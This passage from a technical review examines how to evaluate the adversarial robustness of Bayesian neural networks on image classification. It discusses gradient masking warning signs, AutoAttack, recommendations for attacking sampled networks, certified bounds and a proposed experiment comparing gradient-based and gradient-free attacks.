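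This way of counting can overstate the success of attacks on a model that redraws its weights. Suppose a digit lies close to the decision boundary, and a fresh draw of networks misclassifies it 5% of the time. If twenty attacks each check it once, the chance that at least one appears to succeed is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Evaluators can avoid this by classifying each finished image many times on new draws and counting only consistent errors.

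### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a gradient-based attack is failing because it lacks a useful gradient. Carlini and colleagues list much the same checks.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD follows the same gradient with more steps, so it has probably got stuck |
| A gradient-free attack beats a white-box one | The white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more |
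| Random perturbations succeed where PGD fails | A useful gradient should beat guessing |
| A larger $\epsilon$ doesn't raise the success rate | Every perturbation permitted at the smaller radius is still permitted |
| Accuracy doesn't reach zero at a very large $\epsilon$ | At $\epsilon = 1$, the attacker can replace a 3 with an 8 |

For the random test, Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 points per image, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000. *Adversarial Concurrent Training* (2020) reports a typical curve that passes the last two checks. Against a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, its network's accuracy was 81.5% at a radius of 1 grey level, 43.0% at 10, 0.4% at 50 and zero at 100.

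The 2020 results for HMC networks already showed one of these warning signs, since random-sign perturbations did more damage than PGD. PGD was indeed failing, but this comparison couldn't show whether the posterior or the code was the cause.

Some models may combine gradient masking with real robustness. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high accuracy under white-box attacks and moderate accuracy under black-box attacks as evidence of this combination. By that interpretation, Yuan and colleagues' HMC networks were partly masked and partly robust, since the genetic attack succeeded on many, but far from all, of the inputs where PGD had failed. However, the interpretation is reliable only if the attacks are strong.

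### A model with no warning signs

The signs mostly compare one attack with another, and two attacks can miss the same weakness. Suppose a digit's margin depends on two patterns of signs, $s$ and $r$, which agree on half of the 784 pixels and disagree on the other half. Let $u = \sum_i s_i\eta_i$ and $v = \sum_i r_i\eta_i$ measure how closely a perturbation follows each pattern, and let

$$M = 0.9 - 0.001u^2 - 0.01v$$

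At the image, the slope along $s$ is zero, so FGSM, PGD and ZOO all follow $r$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ they raise $v$ to 78.4 and lower the margin to 0.116, which leaves the label unchanged. They first succeed just above $\epsilon = 0.115$ and continue to succeed at every larger radius. PGD does no worse than FGSM, ZOO does no better than PGD, and random signs hardly change the margin. None of the five warning signs appears. But a perturbation along $s$ lowers the margin to $-5.2$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and changes the label even at $\epsilon = 0.04$.

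Random restarts drawn uniformly from the permitted range rarely help, because PGD turns towards $s$ only if it starts with $|u|$ above 5, and a uniform start does so about once in 500 runs. A start at a random corner of the range, with every pixel at either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, does so about once in 14. Random corners are therefore worth adding to an evaluation, since they take little extra compute.

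*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), for example, concludes from these checks that its defences don't mask gradients. Black-box attacks were weaker than white-box ones, PGD was stronger than FGSM, and plots of the loss were smooth. Each plot varies the input in the gradient's direction and in one random direction perpendicular to it. A plot of the model above would also look smooth, because moving in a random direction barely changes $u$. The paper's better evidence is that accuracy was similar under a gradient-based attack alone and under a suite that includes Square Attack.

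Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and note that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them. Popovic and colleagues' criticism of the five signs concerns networks with injected noise, the defences most similar to a BNN that redraws its weights. Defences are hard to evaluate because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

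### AutoAttack

Evaluators often choose poor step sizes or losses. To reduce this risk, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. This guards against mistakes like the small steps that made ADP ensembles look robust.
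- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a loss based on ratios of logits.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss.
- Square Attack is the only part that doesn't use gradients.

The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) addresses the problem of large logits. With $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the largest and third-largest logits, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

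This ratio stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by the same factor, so, unlike the cross-entropy, this loss doesn't become flat just because the network is very confident. The quotient used against Random Logit Scaling cancels the multiplier in the same way.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different attacks. Any one attack may fail badly on some classifiers, but in their tests at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates may also break different images, as in the example with 60 survivors. AutoAttack is still only a standard minimum. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy.

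AutoAttack is less reliable on a model that redraws its weights, and it greatly overstated the robustness of the randomised defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan. A gradient from a single draw may be mostly noise. Square Attack stores the lowest margin measured so far and compares each new candidate with it. If each measurement has a typical random error of 0.01, then after 1,000 candidates with about the same true margin, the stored value will be about 0.03 too low by chance. The attack will usually reject real improvements smaller than that. Using the same sampled networks for every query removes this noise for all four attacks in AutoAttack.

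### Recommendations for BNNs

Feng and colleagues drew seven recommendations from the errors that they found in earlier work:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the model. For a convex loss, this means attacking the loss of the average, not the average loss.
2. Check that the code applies softmax only once.
3. Freeze the normalisation layers at test time, but leave random components such as dropout switched on.
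4. Monitor the gradients during the attack, which should never vanish.
5. Increase the radius until the model breaks, then look for masked gradients. If it doesn't break, attack one fixed network built from the posterior, or several fixed samples.
6. If PGD fails, try a suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Fit the attack to the whole system. If the system rejects uncertain inputs, for example, the attack should lower the uncertainty as well as change the label.

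These rules are sensible for refuting a claim of robustness, but two of them need to change when the goal is to compare attacks. Under Recommendation 6, evaluators use gradient-free search only when PGD fails. To learn whether robustness carries over, they have to run both attacks on every model, including those that PGD breaks.

Recommendation 4 treats a vanishing gradient as a numerical fault, but according to the theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues, the gradient also vanishes in an ideal BNN. The evaluator can tell the two causes apart by measuring both the logit gradient and the cross-entropy gradient of each sampled network. If the individual cross-entropy gradients are zero while the logit gradients are large, rounding is the cause. If the individual logit gradients are large but their average keeps shrinking as the evaluator adds networks, the gradients are cancelling each other out.

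### Attacks in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have adopted these recommendations unevenly. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked variational BNNs on MNIST with one-step PGD, 50-step PGD and two attacks that target uncertainty, one of them from Feng and colleagues. All four attacks use gradients. At a Euclidean radius of 2, the 50-step attack reduced an undefended BNN's accuracy from 96% to 6%, which supports the view that variational BNNs have no inherent protection.

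Their most robust defence kept 81% under the same attack. It averages the BNN's predictions for the training images, weighting each image by how likely it is to have produced the input. The weights add up to 1, as softmax outputs do, and could saturate in the same way if one training image far outweighs the rest. A gradient-free attack would have been most useful on this defence.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) used both an adaptive version of PGD and Square Attack to test a non-Bayesian network that adds random noise to its hidden activations. On Fashion MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.16$, the network without noise had 0% accuracy under adaptive PGD and 6% under Square Attack. With the most effective type of noise, it had 33% under adaptive PGD and 75% under Square Attack.

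The gradient-free attack did worse than the white-box one, and the gap grew from 6 points to 42 when Preble and colleagues added noise. The warning signs would not flag a weaker gradient-free attack, but noise is a likely reason for the larger gap, since noisy answers mislead a search that compares scores. Repeating Square Attack with the noise fixed would show how much of the 75% would remain. Preble and colleagues also call for tests with more black-box attacks.

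In *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) used HMC on a medical dataset with 30 measurements per patient. They ran only FGSM, separately on each of 100 sampled networks. With their best prior, the attack changed no labels in 76% of outcomes, compared with 58% for the usual normal prior. The comparison gives little evidence about the BNN's own prediction, because they never attacked the averaged output.

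Two of these four papers included a gradient-free attack, counting the 2025 journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues, which used ZOO. None of the four ran a gradient-free attack with long probes on a BNN. Four papers are too few to estimate how common this is in the field.

### Certified bounds

A certificate proves that no perturbation within $\epsilon$ changes the label, so it holds against every attack within that limit, gradient-based or gradient-free. True robust accuracy is at least the share of images with a certificate and at most the share that survives attacks.

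For BNNs, the quantity to certify isn't obvious. Arnstad and colleagues use a measure that Cardelli and colleagues defined in 2019, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior changes its label somewhere in a set $T$ of permitted inputs:

$$p_2 = P\big(\exists\, x' \in T : \text{label}_w(x') \ne \text{label}_w(x) \,\big|\, D\big)$$

They use FGSM to estimate the share of the posterior that is safe, but FGSM can miss adversarial examples, so their estimate doesn't guarantee that this share is safe. Wicker and colleagues (2020) instead computed a guaranteed lower bound on the share by bounding the outputs for whole ranges of weights at once.

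$p_2$ can be small when the averaged prediction is vulnerable and large when it is robust. Suppose that, for some perturbation, 90% of the networks give the correct label a probability of 0.51 and the other 10% give it 0. With two labels, only a tenth of the networks are wrong, but the average probability of the correct label is 0.459, so the BNN's prediction changes. For the opposite case, take the earlier pair of networks with opposite slopes, $0.5 + 3(x_1 - x_2)$ and $0.5 - 3(x_1 - x_2)$, and let an attacker move each coordinate by 0.1. The attacker can push either network's output to $-0.1$, so both are vulnerable and $p_2 = 1$, but their average stays at 0.5.

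The averaged prediction can have its own certificate. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct label's probability under network $i$ never falls below $l_i$ anywhere within $\epsilon$. The averaged probability then never falls below the mean of the $l_i$, and a mean above 0.5 certifies the image for those networks. If the $n$ networks are independent draws from the posterior, Hoeffding's inequality extends this to the exact posterior average, with 99% confidence:

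$$\mathbb{E}_w\big[p_w(y \mid x')\big] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n l_i - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}} \qquad \text{for every permitted } x'$$

With 100 networks the last term is 0.15, so a mean of 0.70 is enough. A real HMC chain would need more samples, because successive ones aren't independent.

This method ignores cancellation, because each $l_i$ comes from that network's own worst perturbation. It would fail to certify the pair above, where averaging provides all the protection. To certify that pair, a verifier has to bound the average as a single model. For an ensemble of 100 networks with 100,000 weights each, that model has ten million weights.

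Verification is already difficult for large ordinary networks, and Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was often infeasible even for modestly sized ones. Faster methods track only the range of each unit's output, which makes their bounds loose. For example, if two units both compute $x$, their difference is always zero, but a method that tracks only their ranges, each from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, allows a difference of up to $2\epsilon$. The excess grows with the radius and usually with each layer. Feng and colleagues note that certified guarantees apply only at much smaller radii than those usually used in tests.

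In 2021, Wicker and colleagues published a method for training BNNs to be easier to certify. Feng and colleagues object that work of this kind departs from proper Bayesian inference. A certificate for a BNN trained this way would also be weak evidence that Bayesian averaging provides robustness, since the robustness could come from training against perturbations.

### An experiment for the Bayesian case

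No published experiment has run corrected gradient-based attacks and long-range gradient-free attacks on the same HMC posteriors. One that did could proceed as follows:

1. Take the HMC networks from the 2020 genetic-attack experiment and from the 2022 table in which PGD left 86.4% accuracy on MNIST. Add some networks with a few hundred weights, like those of Arnstad and colleagues, for which HMC can come much closer to the exact posterior.
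2. Train two controls with the same architecture, a single ordinary network and an ordinary ensemble of 100.
3. Fix 100 networks from each posterior and keep 100 more from a separate chain to check the finished images.
4. Run PGD on the margin of the averaged prediction, with many restarts from random corners, and add a transfer attack from a substitute network.
5. Run Square Attack, the genetic attack and HopSkipJump with the same number of forward passes. As a control for luck, try as many random-sign perturbations as the genetic attack tries candidates.
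6. Repeat this at radii from 0.01 to 0.3 on MNIST, with a few larger radii to confirm that accuracy reaches zero.
7. Count the images that survive every attack, and compute certified bounds wherever a verifier can finish.

The attacks would take little compute. A million forward passes on each of 500 digits, through a fully connected network with 100,000 weights, take about $10^{14}$ arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics card can do in minutes. Most of the compute would go into HMC, because the chains have to run long enough to include both members of the opposed pairs that the theory relies on.

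The disputed case is $\epsilon = 0.1$ on MNIST, where the possible results would mean different things:

| PGD's survivors | Survivors of every attack | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Few | The BNN has little protection, and the earlier PGD figures came from faulty or weak attacks |
| Many | Few | Averaging masks the gradient |
| Many | Many, and no more than for the ordinary ensemble | Averaging helps, but the posterior adds nothing |
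| Many | Many more than for the ordinary ensemble, on both sets of networks | The posterior removes part of the weakness |

Only a certificate could turn the last result into proof. At small radii and on the smallest networks, the certified share of inputs might be close to the share that survives every attack, in which case an undiscovered attack could succeed on few additional inputs.
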